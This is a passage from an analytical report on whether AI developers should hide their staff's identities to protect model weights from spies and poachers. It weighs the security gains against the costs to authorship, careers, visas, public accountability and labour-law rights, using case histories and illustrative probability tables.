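Companies' own publications are better evidence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have put long lists of names in recent model reports, so they can't have a general policy of hiding who works on their models. They may still leave some people out, but a reader can't tell whether a company omitted a security engineer to protect her or because it didn't think she had contributed to the model.

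Some of the lists partly hide who people are. ByteDance's includes internal aliases, and DeepSeek's gives a few people only as initials. Neither company says this is for security, and the aliases may just be the names colleagues use. Leaving out people's roles, as Google did for Gemini 2.5, probably hinders a spy more than a few initials do. Collective authorship removes the names altogether, though companies can have other reasons for it. Apple went further and for years kept its AI researchers from publishing at all.

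### How outsiders found SSI's researchers

SSI's silence lasted less than nine months from its founding. On 2 March 2025, Globes named four people SSI had hired in Tel Aviv, around a fifth of the company if the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of about 20 employees was right. Globes had already reported which building the office would be in.

Globes did not explain how it had identified the four, but its article shows that people have many ties that don't depend on LinkedIn. One of the four was on unpaid leave from a university post. Universities keep staff pages online, and a lecturer's students and colleagues notice when he stops teaching. Others had come from well-known companies, where former teammates usually hear where someone has gone. A handful came from Google Research, and several departures from one place within a few months are easier to notice than one.

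SSI's recruiting also revealed who worked there. The company used no recruitment firms and found people by word of mouth between friends. This kept job adverts off the internet, but everyone an employee approached learned that the employee worked at SSI, including those who turned the job down and had little reason to keep quiet. An industry executive told Globes that the company had no team leaders and that everyone worked on one project.

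At a developer with thousands of staff, an adversary learns little about access from a name alone, because most employees can't reach the weights. At a company of 20 where everyone works on the same thing, such as SSI, most of the technical staff probably have access. SSI therefore has more to gain from hiding names than a large developer, but its staff are also easier to find through friends, because they are few and come from a small professional community.

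Concealment still worked in part. Most of the staff stayed unnamed in that article, and Globes could say only that one of the four had "probably" joined about six months earlier. A journalist with sources in Tel Aviv could find the four, as could a foreign intelligence service with a local contact. A stranger with a search engine would have had far more trouble until Globes published their names, which made finding them easy. CTech soon repeated one of the names.

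SSI's experience is a poor test of whether concealment prevents poaching. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates* records that co-founder Daniel Gross left and that executives went to Meta. But Gross was a famous investor whom SSI had introduced as a founder, so Meta didn't need to discover him. Nobody has published how many of SSI's less visible researchers received offers from rivals, or how that compares with similar researchers elsewhere.

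### Why old records limit what hiding can do

When a researcher joins a company in secret, their earlier papers, theses, talks and profiles remain available. These describe the person's expertise, which changes more slowly than their employer. If a profile lists a job at Google that ended last summer and nothing since, a reader can also tell that something is missing.

Old lists of names can stay useful for a long time. DeepSeek's core team has been stable, so if the company had stopped publishing names in January 2025, an adversary with copies of the earlier lists would still have had a good record of that team 20 months later.

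Hiding names would have helped newcomers much more. DeepSeek's September 2026 report added at least 200 names to its research list. Omitting them would have avoided this record of the newcomers, but not their own profiles or job announcements. A developer that starts hiding staff now can therefore expect little protection for its best-known researchers and more for the people it hires next, with the benefit growing as current staff leave.

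### What silence gives away

An adversary can also learn something from the hiding itself. The famous example is Georgy Flyorov (often spelled Flerov), a Soviet physicist. In 1940 he and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he served in the air force and followed foreign scientists' publications on uranium in his spare time.

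Papers on atomic subjects disappeared from the journals from the end of 1940, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). Some of the missing work was being held back, including two letters on the discovery of plutonium that American researchers sent to the *Physical Review*, whose details remained unpublished until after the war (Bernstein, *Secrets*). Flyorov concluded from the missing papers that scientists abroad were working on a bomb. After his letters to a lower official went unanswered, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to say so (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*).

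Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have mattered much. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, though Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it may have played some role. Soviet intelligence already had much better information. In the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian, says that a spy's copy of a secret British report on how to build a bomb had reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before the letter. Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. In September 1942, after other intelligence had arrived about German research, Stalin ordered work on a uranium bomb to resume.

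Flyorov could tell from the missing papers that the work had become secret, but not how it was going. German journals had gone as quiet as American ones, though Germany decided in effect not to build a bomb and the United States built one. The censorship was also public knowledge. During the war, TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

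Publishing would have helped the Soviet Union more than the silence Flyorov noticed, from which he learned only that other people had secrets. Holloway describes a paper on critical mass, the amount of material a chain reaction needs, that the physicist Rudolf Peierls published in Britain after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used its method to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. The silence probably still helped the Allies more than it hurt them, which matters for any argument against secrecy that cites Flyorov.

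The comparison with AI is also loose because Flyorov didn't know the project existed when he noticed a missing subject, whereas everybody knows that OpenAI and Google train advanced models. Silence at these companies could instead reveal a change, such as a topic that disappears from a company's papers just as it becomes commercially important, or a specialist who publishes every few months and then stops after moving to a new team. Such gaps also have innocent explanations. People become managers, take parental leave or lose interest in a subject, and a busy company may stop publishing for a while. A language model could now list the gaps, but it takes someone with Flyorov's knowledge of the field to tell which ones mean something.

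A rule that covers all staff reveals less than one that covers only people with sensitive jobs. If everyone at a company leaves their employer off their profiles, the omission doesn't single out those with sensitive jobs.

### Making the search more expensive

Supporters of concealment can accept all of this and still argue that hiding names helps by making each target harder to find, even if it doesn't keep every adversary out. Globes had to search for people it could otherwise have found in minutes, and it reported only four. A stalker might give up when faced with that search, while a spy would carry on but have to ask more people for introductions, any of whom might mention it to the company.

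Cheap AI profiling weakens this reply where the information is merely scattered or buried in a long list, but not where it is absent.

The invented developer with 3,000 staff and 60 access holders shows roughly how much extra work concealment might create for an adversary. Originally, 80% of the access holders had a public sign of infrastructure work, which put 48 of them on the adversary's shortlist of 195 people. If the developer persuaded enough of them to remove the sign that only 20% of access holders still had it, the shortlist would have 159 people, including 12 access holders. The adversary would then have to approach about 13 people, on average, to reach one access holder, up from about four.

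Suppose also that each access holder who is approached has a 5% chance of giving the adversary what it wants, whatever the others do. This number is invented as well. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each access holder, so the chance of at least one success is:

Before: 1 − 0.95^48 ≈ 0.91, or 91%

After: 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46, or 46%

Hiding 36 of the 48 visible access holders has only halved the adversary's chance of success, because the adversary needs just one person to say yes and 48 were many more than enough. If the developer could hide ten more, leaving two, the chance would fall from 46% to about 10%. Hiding those ten would make almost as much difference as hiding the first 36, so a policy that stops partway misses much of the benefit.

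Concealment looks more effective if the staff are harder to deceive. If the adversary has a 0.5% chance of success with each access holder, instead of 5%, concealment lowers its overall chance from 21% to 6%, almost in proportion to the number of people hidden.

An adversary could try to make up for the loss by approaching people who are not on the shortlist, but the 48 hidden access holders could be any of the other 2,841 employees. To reach as many access holders as before, the adversary would have to approach about 2,300 people on average, instead of the original 195, and could not do so without being noticed.

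### What changes if someone reports the approach

The calculation so far assumes that the adversary can contact everybody on the shortlist without anyone telling the security team, which is unrealistic with 195 approaches. Suppose instead that each approach has a 2% chance of leading to a report, and that the first report ends the operation because the company warns everyone else. The adversary contacts people on the shortlist in random order until somebody cooperates, somebody reports the approach or the names run out.

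The table gives the results. The last row is for a different policy, in which three in four people on the original shortlist remove the sign, whether or not they have access.

| Who removes the sign | Names on the shortlist | Access holders among them | Chance of success if nobody reports | Chance of success if 2% of approaches are reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 195 | 48 | 91% | 38% |
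| Three-quarters of the access holders who have it | 159 | 12 | 46% | 16% |
| Three-quarters of everyone who has it | 49 | 12 | 46% | 31% |

In this example, even rare reporting does more than concealment. If each approach has a 2% chance of being reported, the adversary's chance of success falls from 91% to 38%, even with no staff hidden. A 20% chance of reporting would lower it to about 6%, or to about 2% when combined with concealment. These figures assume that one report is enough to stop the adversary. Reporting would help much less if the company filed the report and warned nobody, and staff may not report an approach that feels like an ordinary friendship or job offer.

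The last row shows the drawback of hiding all staff equally. Hiding ordinary staff along with the access holders removes people without access from the adversary's shortlist. Their presence had helped the developer, because each one wasted the adversary's time and might have reported the approach. Access holders still make up about a quarter of the shortlist, as before, so the policy would make little difference to an adversary who planned only five careful approaches.

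Hiding only the access holders avoids this but runs into Flyorov's problem. Suppose the 36 access holders who removed the sign did so by deleting their profiles, and that 3% of the other staff, or 88 people, have no profile either. An adversary with a full list of employees, such as a stolen staff directory, could look for people without a profile. Of those 124 people, 36 (29%) would be access holders, a slightly better shortlist than the original. Access holders would do better to keep a dull profile than to have none.

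The calculation leaves out some things that would help the adversary. The adversary might find the hidden access holders through a former colleague or by breaking into a supplier's computers. The 12 people who remain visible may also be senior engineers with long public careers, who are the hardest to hide and may have the most access. Attempts on different people are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If one person falls for a fake recruiter, colleagues with the same worries about pay may fall for it too.

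Other factors left out here would help the developer. A person who gives in may have less access than the adversary hoped, and if copying the weights requires two people's approval, one person giving in is not enough. A developer could replace some of the invented numbers by measuring how much the number of public signs falls after it asks staff to remove them. No developer has yet published that figure, or a count of suspicious approaches before and after the request.

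## What would science, careers and public accountability lose?

A developer that hides its researchers' names gets most of the security benefit, while much of the harm falls on other people. How much they lose depends on what the developer hides. Removing people's roles from contributor lists would barely affect science, but forbidding a researcher to name their employer could hurt that person's career for years.

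### What a name on a paper does

Authorship makes researchers accountable for a paper as well as giving them credit for it. The best-known rules, in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, require an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or revise the text, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for all of it. Being accountable means making sure that somebody investigates any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity. Authors should also know which co-author is responsible for which part. Pennock (2024) argues that signing a paper is more about authorising it as a fair account of the evidence than about having written the text.

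An author's promise to take responsibility for a paper counts for more if breaking it has consequences. In May 2026, Research Information reports, arXiv warned that authors could lose the right to submit for a year if a paper contained clear evidence of unchecked AI output, a threat that works on people who want to publish again the next year. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however they produced it.

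Names also expose conflicts of interest. When a company signs a safety test in place of its authors, readers can see the main conflict more easily than from a list of names: the seller tested its own product. But they can't see personal ties, such as an author's second job at a university or a stake in a firm that sells safety tests.

Finally, readers need someone who can answer questions about a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expects one corresponding author to stay available after publication to respond to criticism, so naming one author is enough to meet this need.

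Today's longest author lists serve accountability and careers poorly. Google's list for Gemini 2.5 doesn't give roles, so a reader who doubts one of the safety tests can't tell who ran it. If Google signed as a company and named one person to answer questions about the tests, readers would know whom to ask, and far fewer people would be exposed as possible targets. The people on the list would lose some credit, but being one of thousands of names does little for anyone's career.

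### What publishers permit

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science journals and conference papers, has some of the strictest authorship rules. ACM (2023) accepts only an "identifiable human being" as an author. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists collective authorship, which credits a group instead of individuals, as a violation. ACM does allow pseudonyms if it has the person's real contact details, so a researcher could publish under an invented name but could not list "OpenAI" as the author.

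arXiv is more relaxed about groups. According to its help page *Title and Abstract Fields*, a named collaboration can appear alone in the catalogue entry if the paper itself lists every author and affiliation. It is strict about honesty, however. Under *Identity and Affiliation*, misrepresenting either one can lead to permanent suspension, so an engineer at a developer would take a risk by signing as an "independent researcher".

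| Body | Anonymous or pseudonymous authors | Team or company name | AI model as author |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Everyone who qualifies as an author should be identified | Yes, if the responsible members are identified | No |
| ACM | Pseudonyms only, with real contact details | No | No |
| arXiv | No anonymous papers or false identities | In the catalogue entry only | No |

The leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, hide authors' names from reviewers but publish them once a paper is accepted. This anonymity lasts months and is meant to keep the review fair, not to protect the author. None of the three has a well-known procedure for staying anonymous permanently. ACM's rules cover its own conferences, including the data-mining conference KDD. Mandryk (2023), in *ACM Publications Policy*, explains that ACM's conferences on human-computer interaction permit pseudonyms,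 but authors must be human beings whom the organisers can identify at submission.

Some publishers make exceptions for authors in danger. De Gruyter's *Authorship Policy* allows anonymity if naming an author would create a credible risk to their life, liberty or personal safety. The author explains the risk in writing and gives the journal their legal name in confidence. The article carries a note that the journal knows the author's identity. AfricArXiv, an African paper server, describes a similar procedure in its *Policy on Pseudonymous Submissions for Scholars at Risk*.

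The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) has given journal editors non-binding advice on several requests to publish anonymously or under pseudonyms. In one case, people who had entered a competition outside office hours wanted to publish under pseudonyms. COPE council members unanimously thought this unjustified. They said that only a danger such as arrest or violence would justify it, and that the editor would still need the real names. But when a climate journal asked about anonymous papers after "gag orders" at the US Environmental Protection Agency, COPE supported the idea in principle, on the grounds that minimising harm matters more than transparency. The Council of Science Editors, in a passage that Editage quotes, goes further and counts the loss of a job as a possible reason for anonymity.

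An AI researcher who had received credible threats would probably qualify under most of these exceptions. A researcher whose employer feared that spies might notice her probably would not, because the danger is to the company's secrets rather than to her. Even a successful request only moves the name to a confidential file, which could be stolen or accidentally exposed, as the names of ICLR's reviewers were in 2025.

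Developers can avoid all these rules by publishing on their own websites, as they often do with model reports. The rules matter only if a company wants the standing that a journal or conference gives, or arXiv's readers.

### Papers signed by a company or a model

In 2026 mathematicians began to argue about who should sign a proof that an AI model has found. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share had risen from 4% in April, and that 6% of papers in August credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

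Both practices conflict with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. Its signatories say that credit and responsibility belong to humans, and that specific authors should take both for each result.

*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, quotes OpenAI's explanation for not claiming human authorship of ten results it published in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. But the arguments came from the model, so claiming human authorship would "misrepresent" what the model and the people had each done. One of the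 declaration's authors called this "extremely political", because the company was taking all the responsibility and none of the credit. The post adds that OpenAI would have to find human authors to publish the results in an ACM journal.

OpenAI's position has some merit. A company still exists after the employees who prepared a paper have left, and it has more money than they do if somebody sues. It is also odd to credit people for an argument they did not think of. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, instead places responsibility on the scientists, who must oversee the model, disclose what it did and answer questions from colleagues and the public. The model cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. On this view, Anthropic's practice is harder to defend than OpenAI's, since Claude can't be accountable for anything.

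Both sides argue about credit, honesty and responsibility, and neither company is known to have given security as a reason. But the company signature does have a security effect by withholding the names of the people who ran an unreleased model, which would have hinted at who has access to it. The hint would be weak, because being able to use a model is very different from being able to copy its weights.

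OpenAI has also done the reverse by adding an author's name to a paper. *What does generative AI mean for science?* (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett) describes a February 2026 physics paper that lists Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT.

Mathematics can probably manage without named authors better than most fields. Since the 1930s, a group of mostly French mathematicians has published influential textbooks under the invented name "Nicolas Bourbaki". A reader can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and a computer can check one written in Lean, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Checking a developer's safety test requires access to both the model and the test, so names matter more there.

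Students have the most to lose when companies take the credit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in the autumn of 2026, about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against a student competition at Caltech that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to support. One of their fears was that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". Both companies withdrew, and the organisers changed the task from proving new theorems to finding better proofs of old ones. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman doubts that any rule about signatures can protect human credit for long, because mathematicians usually cite only the latest work they rely on, and AI will produce more and more of that work.

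### What researchers use their names for

A signed paper or a public job title makes it easier to get the next job. An employer who has read a candidate's work already knows part of what an interview would test, and recruiters can only approach people they can find. Offers from rivals also raise pay for researchers who stay, since their employer may have to match them. Hiding researchers' identities weakens this pressure and saves the developer money, so employees have reason to be sceptical when it says its only purpose is to protect against spies.

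A researcher whose name is kept from the public can still use private references when applying for jobs. A former manager can describe secret work in general terms, and a hiring company can set its own tests. This helps a lot in a field as small as AI, where Safe Superintelligence, for example, recruited almost entirely through friends. But references depend on existing friendships, which favours people who studied at the right universities or have already worked at a leading developer. They also depend on the goodwill of a manager whom the researcher may be trying to leave.

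Immigrants have another reason to need a public record. The United States offers people of "extraordinary ability" a temporary visa, the O-1A, and a route to permanent residence, the EB-1A. An applicant without a major international prize normally has to meet at least three of eight criteria for the visa, or three of ten for residence. The criteria include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, press coverage of the applicant, judging other people's work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay.

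Someone who has published nothing can therefore still qualify. A well-paid engineer at a famous developer can submit payslips and a letter about her critical role, and the government does not publish her application. But she must meet a third criterion, and several of the others are hard to meet without publications. Journals and conferences recruit reviewers from among published researchers, and journalists rarely write about people they have never heard of. Officials also judge whether the evidence as a whole shows sustained acclaim, which is hard to demonstrate for someone whose work is secret.

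Applicants can file for an EB-1A without an employer, which makes it valuable to someone who wants to change jobs or start a company. A researcher with papers published under her name can assemble much of the application alone, but one whose work is secret needs a detailed letter from the company she may want to leave.

### Did secrecy hurt Apple?

Apple is the usual example of a company that hurt its AI work by hiding its researchers. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy*, which summarises a 2015 Bloomberg article, reports that Apple's researchers attended conferences but presented no papers, and did not say who they worked for unless asked directly. According to Graham Taylor, a professor at the University of Guelph, new AI hires could not update their LinkedIn profiles or announce the job on Twitter. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of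 modern AI, said that "the really strong people" did not want to work in a closed environment. They asked whom they would work with, how much freedom they would have, and whether they would remain part of the scientific community.

Apple changed course in December 2016, when its head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told the NeurIPS conference that its researchers could publish. A first paper with named authors appeared the same month. The following year Apple started an online machine learning journal, but credited the early articles to teams. It has since published reports on its models that name many individual contributors.

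Apple's reversal is better evidence that secrecy was hurting the company than Bengio's and Taylor's complaints are. Both were academics with their own reasons to want companies to be open, whereas Apple had no obvious reason to give up secrecy unless it was doing harm. But the reversal doesn't show how much harm. Business Insider's *Apple's culture of secrecy is reportedly hurting its artificial intelligence efforts* notes that Apple had hired influential researchers from Microsoft despite its rules, and nobody has counted the researchers who turned Apple down.

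The episode is even weaker evidence about the effect of hiding names alone, because Apple hid the work as well. Bengio mainly complained about being cut off from other scientists. A researcher who can publish a method under a team's name and discuss it at conferences loses much less than Apple's staff did in 2015. Openness did not make Apple a leader in AI either, and hundreds of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Many strong researchers now join developers that publish little about their best models, probably because the pay is very high and few universities can afford the computing power. Secrecy may still put people off, but it no longer seems decisive.

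### Credit that comes late

A developer could hide names now and reveal them later, as governments sometimes do. Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and internet commerce relies on it. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed the idea in an internal paper in 1970. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson each found a practical method, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret. Researchers in the United States independently discovered the same ideas and published them from 1976 onwards. The best-known method, RSA, is named after the initials of three of those researchers.

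GCHQ publicly credited its own inventors in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The disclosure corrected the historical record but did not change who received the rewards. The Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, went to the inventors of RSA for 2002 and to Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two other pioneers of the field, for 2015. Those choices were defensible because the published work, not GCHQ's, changed the world, but they show that late credit can bring fewer rewards than timely credit.

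As with Apple, GCHQ hid the discovery along with the names. William Gosset's case is closer to what an AI developer might do. His employer, the Guinness brewery, let him publish only under a pseudonym. In 1908, writing as "Student", he described a way to draw conclusions from small samples, and scientists have used Student's t-test ever since. Leading statisticians knew who he was, so he had a reputation among the people whose opinion mattered most to him. An AI researcher might manage the same, though a patient spy would soon learn a name that the whole profession knew.

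Delaying the publication of names for long enough to protect researchers can also hurt their careers. A junior researcher needs credit within a year or two, before the next job or visa application. But DeepSeek's core team hardly changed in 20 months, so a list of names held back for that long would still have identified most of the current team. Delay works best for people who change roles quickly, because their old records soon become a poor guide to what they can access.

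### Who could warn the public?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

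These statements would have carried less weight without names. Robinson's criticism matters because he was responsible for the documents in which OpenAI tells the public how safe its models are. Readers can look up what such a person worked on, ask whether they have a grievance or a rival business, and see whether former colleagues contradict them. These checks don't prove that the warning is right, but they help readers decide how seriously to take it.

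A policy of hiding staff would not silence former employees, since they could give up anonymity on the day they resign and journalists could confirm their old jobs from contracts or colleagues. Current employees would lose more, because they could not credibly reassure or warn anyone if nobody knew what their job was.

Anonymous warnings can work too. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their signatures showed that people still at OpenAI agreed, but the letter would have been much weaker if all 13 had been anonymous, because the named signatories gave it credibility.

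Researchers can also be publicly known without being free to talk. Many at Google DeepMind have put their names on papers for years. Yet *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that staff in London feel gagged by an agreement not to disparage the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and those who spoke to the newspaper did so anonymously, which let them inform the public despite the agreement. The Leiden Declaration demands that companies working with mathematicians respect their employees' freedom to speak openly about corporate policies.

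Outsiders would lose more if nobody knew who did a developer's safety work. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that nearly half of the company's roughly 30 staff working on long-term safety had left. Readers could check part of his total because several of the departures were public. If the team had been anonymous, no outsider could have tested his claim.

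Instead of naming its researchers, a developer could publish the size of its safety team and how many people leave each year, and let an independent auditor check the figures against the staff list. This would be more informative than an author list, which shows departures late and leaves out anyone who isn't credited. But the company would decide who counts as safety staff, and could keep the number steady by moving people into that category, which would be harder to do unnoticed if their names were public.

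### People who never chose publicity

Most employees have not sought a public role. A technician who repaired a training run at night may be named in a technical report because the company wanted to be generous with credit. The credit does little for her if her next employer hires on references, and she has as much interest as anyone in not being followed home. COPE's advice on authors in political danger, reproduced in *How political situations affect author safety* (2024), puts human safety before publication ethics and lets editors remove a name after publication, but copies of the original would remain.

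Her interest conflicts less with accountability than it first appears. The public mainly needs to know who decides to release a model, who leads the safety tests and who answers for the results. Most of these people are senior, and many are already well known. A spy looking for weights is often more interested in the engineers who run the storage systems, and the public would learn almost nothing about how the company behaves from their names. The two groups overlap at a small company, and some safety researchers need direct access to weights for their experiments. But a developer with thousands of staff should be able to name most of the people the public needs to know about without naming those engineers.

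Careers are harder to protect in this way because the people with the most to lose are often junior. The executives who would approve a policy of unsigned work already have reputations and will keep them. Suppose two researchers each spend three years on work they cannot sign. The gap covers a sixth of the record of the one who had already published for 15 years, but half the record of the one who had published for three. If the junior researcher also needs a visa, she may depend on the employer that hid her work to describe it to the immigration authorities.

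## What may employers ask of staff, and which measures fit the risk?

An AI developer in the United States can decide almost freely what its own papers say about its staff. It has much less control over what employees write about themselves, because US labour law protects people who talk publicly about their working conditions. European law does more to protect people who would rather stay out of public records.

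### Rules on naming an employer in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, so a research manager who can hire or discipline people may have no protection. A company can break the law by having a rule that discourages employees from using this right, even if it never punishes anyone.

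The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, adopted its current test for such rules in August 2023, in the Stericycle case, and describes it in *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*. The agency's General Counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, must prove that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from exercising their rights. The Board then presumes that the rule is unlawful. The employer can rebut this by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not serve that interest.

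Protecting model weights from spies would probably count as a substantial interest. The employer would have more trouble showing that no narrower rule would work. A ban on naming the company on LinkedIn applies to its lawyers and recruiters as well as the engineers who can copy the weights, and the Board could ask why the company didn't forbid only descriptions of sensitive systems. No well-known case involves a company defending such a ban by pointing to espionage.

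The closest examples are old. In a 2012 NLRB report, the General Counsel considered a clinical laboratory company's requirement that its roughly 30,000 employees get approval before identifying themselves online as its staff. The General Counsel concluded that the requirement was unlawful and "particularly harmful", because employees use profile pages to find and contact each other.

A rule phrased as advice may still be unlawful. Open Legal Blog Archive's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Second Report on Social Media Cases* (2012) says the same report objected to a policy that employees "should generally avoid identifying themselves" as employees of the company, even though the policy made an exception for discussing working conditions "in an appropriate manner". Safe Superintelligence reportedly discourages staff from naming the company, which sounds similar.

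Context can make an otherwise unlawful rule acceptable, though. A drugstore chain told employees not to refer to it by name in personal posts, and the General Counsel accepted this because the rule appeared in a section about promotional content. The General Counsel also accepted that the chain could forbid staff to reveal launch dates and pending reorganisations. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably forbid an engineer to name an unreleased model or describe the system that stores it. The General Counsel's views were a prosecutor's opinions, not Board rulings, and they applied an older test that Stericycle builds on.

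Employers can't always require staff to identify themselves. XpertHR's *Employers May Not Require Employees to Use Their Real Names* describes a memo objecting to a rule at the pharmacy chain CVS that required employees to identify themselves when they posted about the company.

The Board may soon overturn Stericycle. General Counsel Crystal Carey confirms in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she is asking it to do so in a case involving Honeywell. She told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. By custom the Board reverses a precedent only if at least three members vote to do so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), and the appointment of James Macy on 17 August made that possible.

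The Board has since started to use its new majority. In September it reversed a precedent that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during pickets (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). In October it upheld a restriction on the use of company technology (Law360, *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*). Neither decision concerned Stericycle. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, confirmed on 27 August that the 2023 test still applied, and no reversal seems to have been reported by November.

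Reversing Stericycle would not clearly make a ban on naming the employer lawful. Even under Boeing, the earlier test that was friendlier to employers, a previous NLRB General Counsel thought that rules on using the employer's name needed individual scrutiny, according to National Law Review's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Employer-Friendly Work Rule Guidance*.

Enforcement has already softened. Proskauer's *No Harm, No Foul* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Carey encouraged regional offices to police workplace rules less aggressively. The Board also can't fine a company, though it can order the company to withdraw a rule and to reinstate anyone it fired unlawfully, with back pay. A developer might consider that an acceptable risk, but a public case about its secrecy rule would draw attention to the people the rule was meant to hide.

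### California, Britain and the European Union

Many AI developers have their main offices in California, where state law adds protections that don't depend on the Board. Employers there may not forbid employees to disclose information about working conditions or punish them for doing so. This protects employees even when they act alone, whereas federal law usually requires them to act with colleagues. The state law doesn't permit anyone to reveal trade secrets. A complaint about long hours at an AI developer means little to the public if the employee can't name the developer.

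California also protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to someone in charge at work. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

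The AI act doesn't cover statements to journalists, and its definition excludes many engineers who maintain computing clusters. It also doesn't give researchers the right to put their names on papers. A secrecy rule could therefore comply with the act and still make it hard for outsiders to judge a warning. To be safe, any such rule should state that it doesn't restrict protected reports or discussion of working conditions.

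Britain has no equivalent of the Board's review of company rules. An employment tribunal typically looks at a rule only after someone has lost their job, and asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed them for breaking it. British law does cancel any contract term that would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure. This limits the agreement that Google DeepMind's London staff have complained about, although disclosures to the press qualify only under strict conditions.

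US and European law differ more on data protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, an employer needs a legal basis for publishing an employee's details, and the employee may be able to object. An engineer therefore has a better argument for staying off her employer's staff page in Europe than in the US, although US labour law better supports her if she wants to name her employer.

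### What staff can have removed

California's Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request through a state website to every registered data broker (a company that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship). Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the data they hold on the people who made them. They must also keep deleting new data about those people, so staff don't have to repeat the request every few months.

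The act has large gaps. It doesn't cover public government records, such as property deeds, so a researcher who rents her home may benefit more from the act than one who owns. It also exempts information that people have made public themselves, which may let a workforce-data firm keep a career history copied from an open profile. LinkedIn doesn't count as a broker for details that its users supplied. Employees in other states can't use the website, though their employer can pay for a commercial removal service.

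Europeans can ask a much wider range of organisations, including those that run staff directories, to erase their data, but these may refuse on grounds such as journalism or scientific research. No law reliably removes names from published papers, granted patents or US donation records.

Deleting data also doesn't help once an adversary has a copy. Lisenbee's *Covert Connections* cites the theft of records on more than 22 million Americans from the US government's personnel office, which came to light in the mid-2010s. Removal requests are a sensible defence against a stalker who would otherwise buy an address for a few dollars, but they offer little protection against an intelligence service with its own archive.

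### Seven measures, from a briefing to a ban

The table orders the measures by how much they restrict staff. This isn't the order of their usefulness.

| Measure | What it denies an adversary | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on joining | An approach that nobody recognises or reports | An hour or two per person, and regular reminders | The approach looks like an ordinary job offer or friendship |
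| Removal of home and contact details | A cheap route to someone's door or private phone | Fees and repeated checks | Property records and old copies remain, and a stranger can follow someone from the office |
| Vaguer job descriptions | Clues to who runs infrastructure or security | Genuine recruiters learn less too | Talks, code and colleagues' posts still reveal the work |
| Delayed job announcements | News of who is new and easy to deceive | Some months of lower visibility | Friends or a former employer reveal the move |
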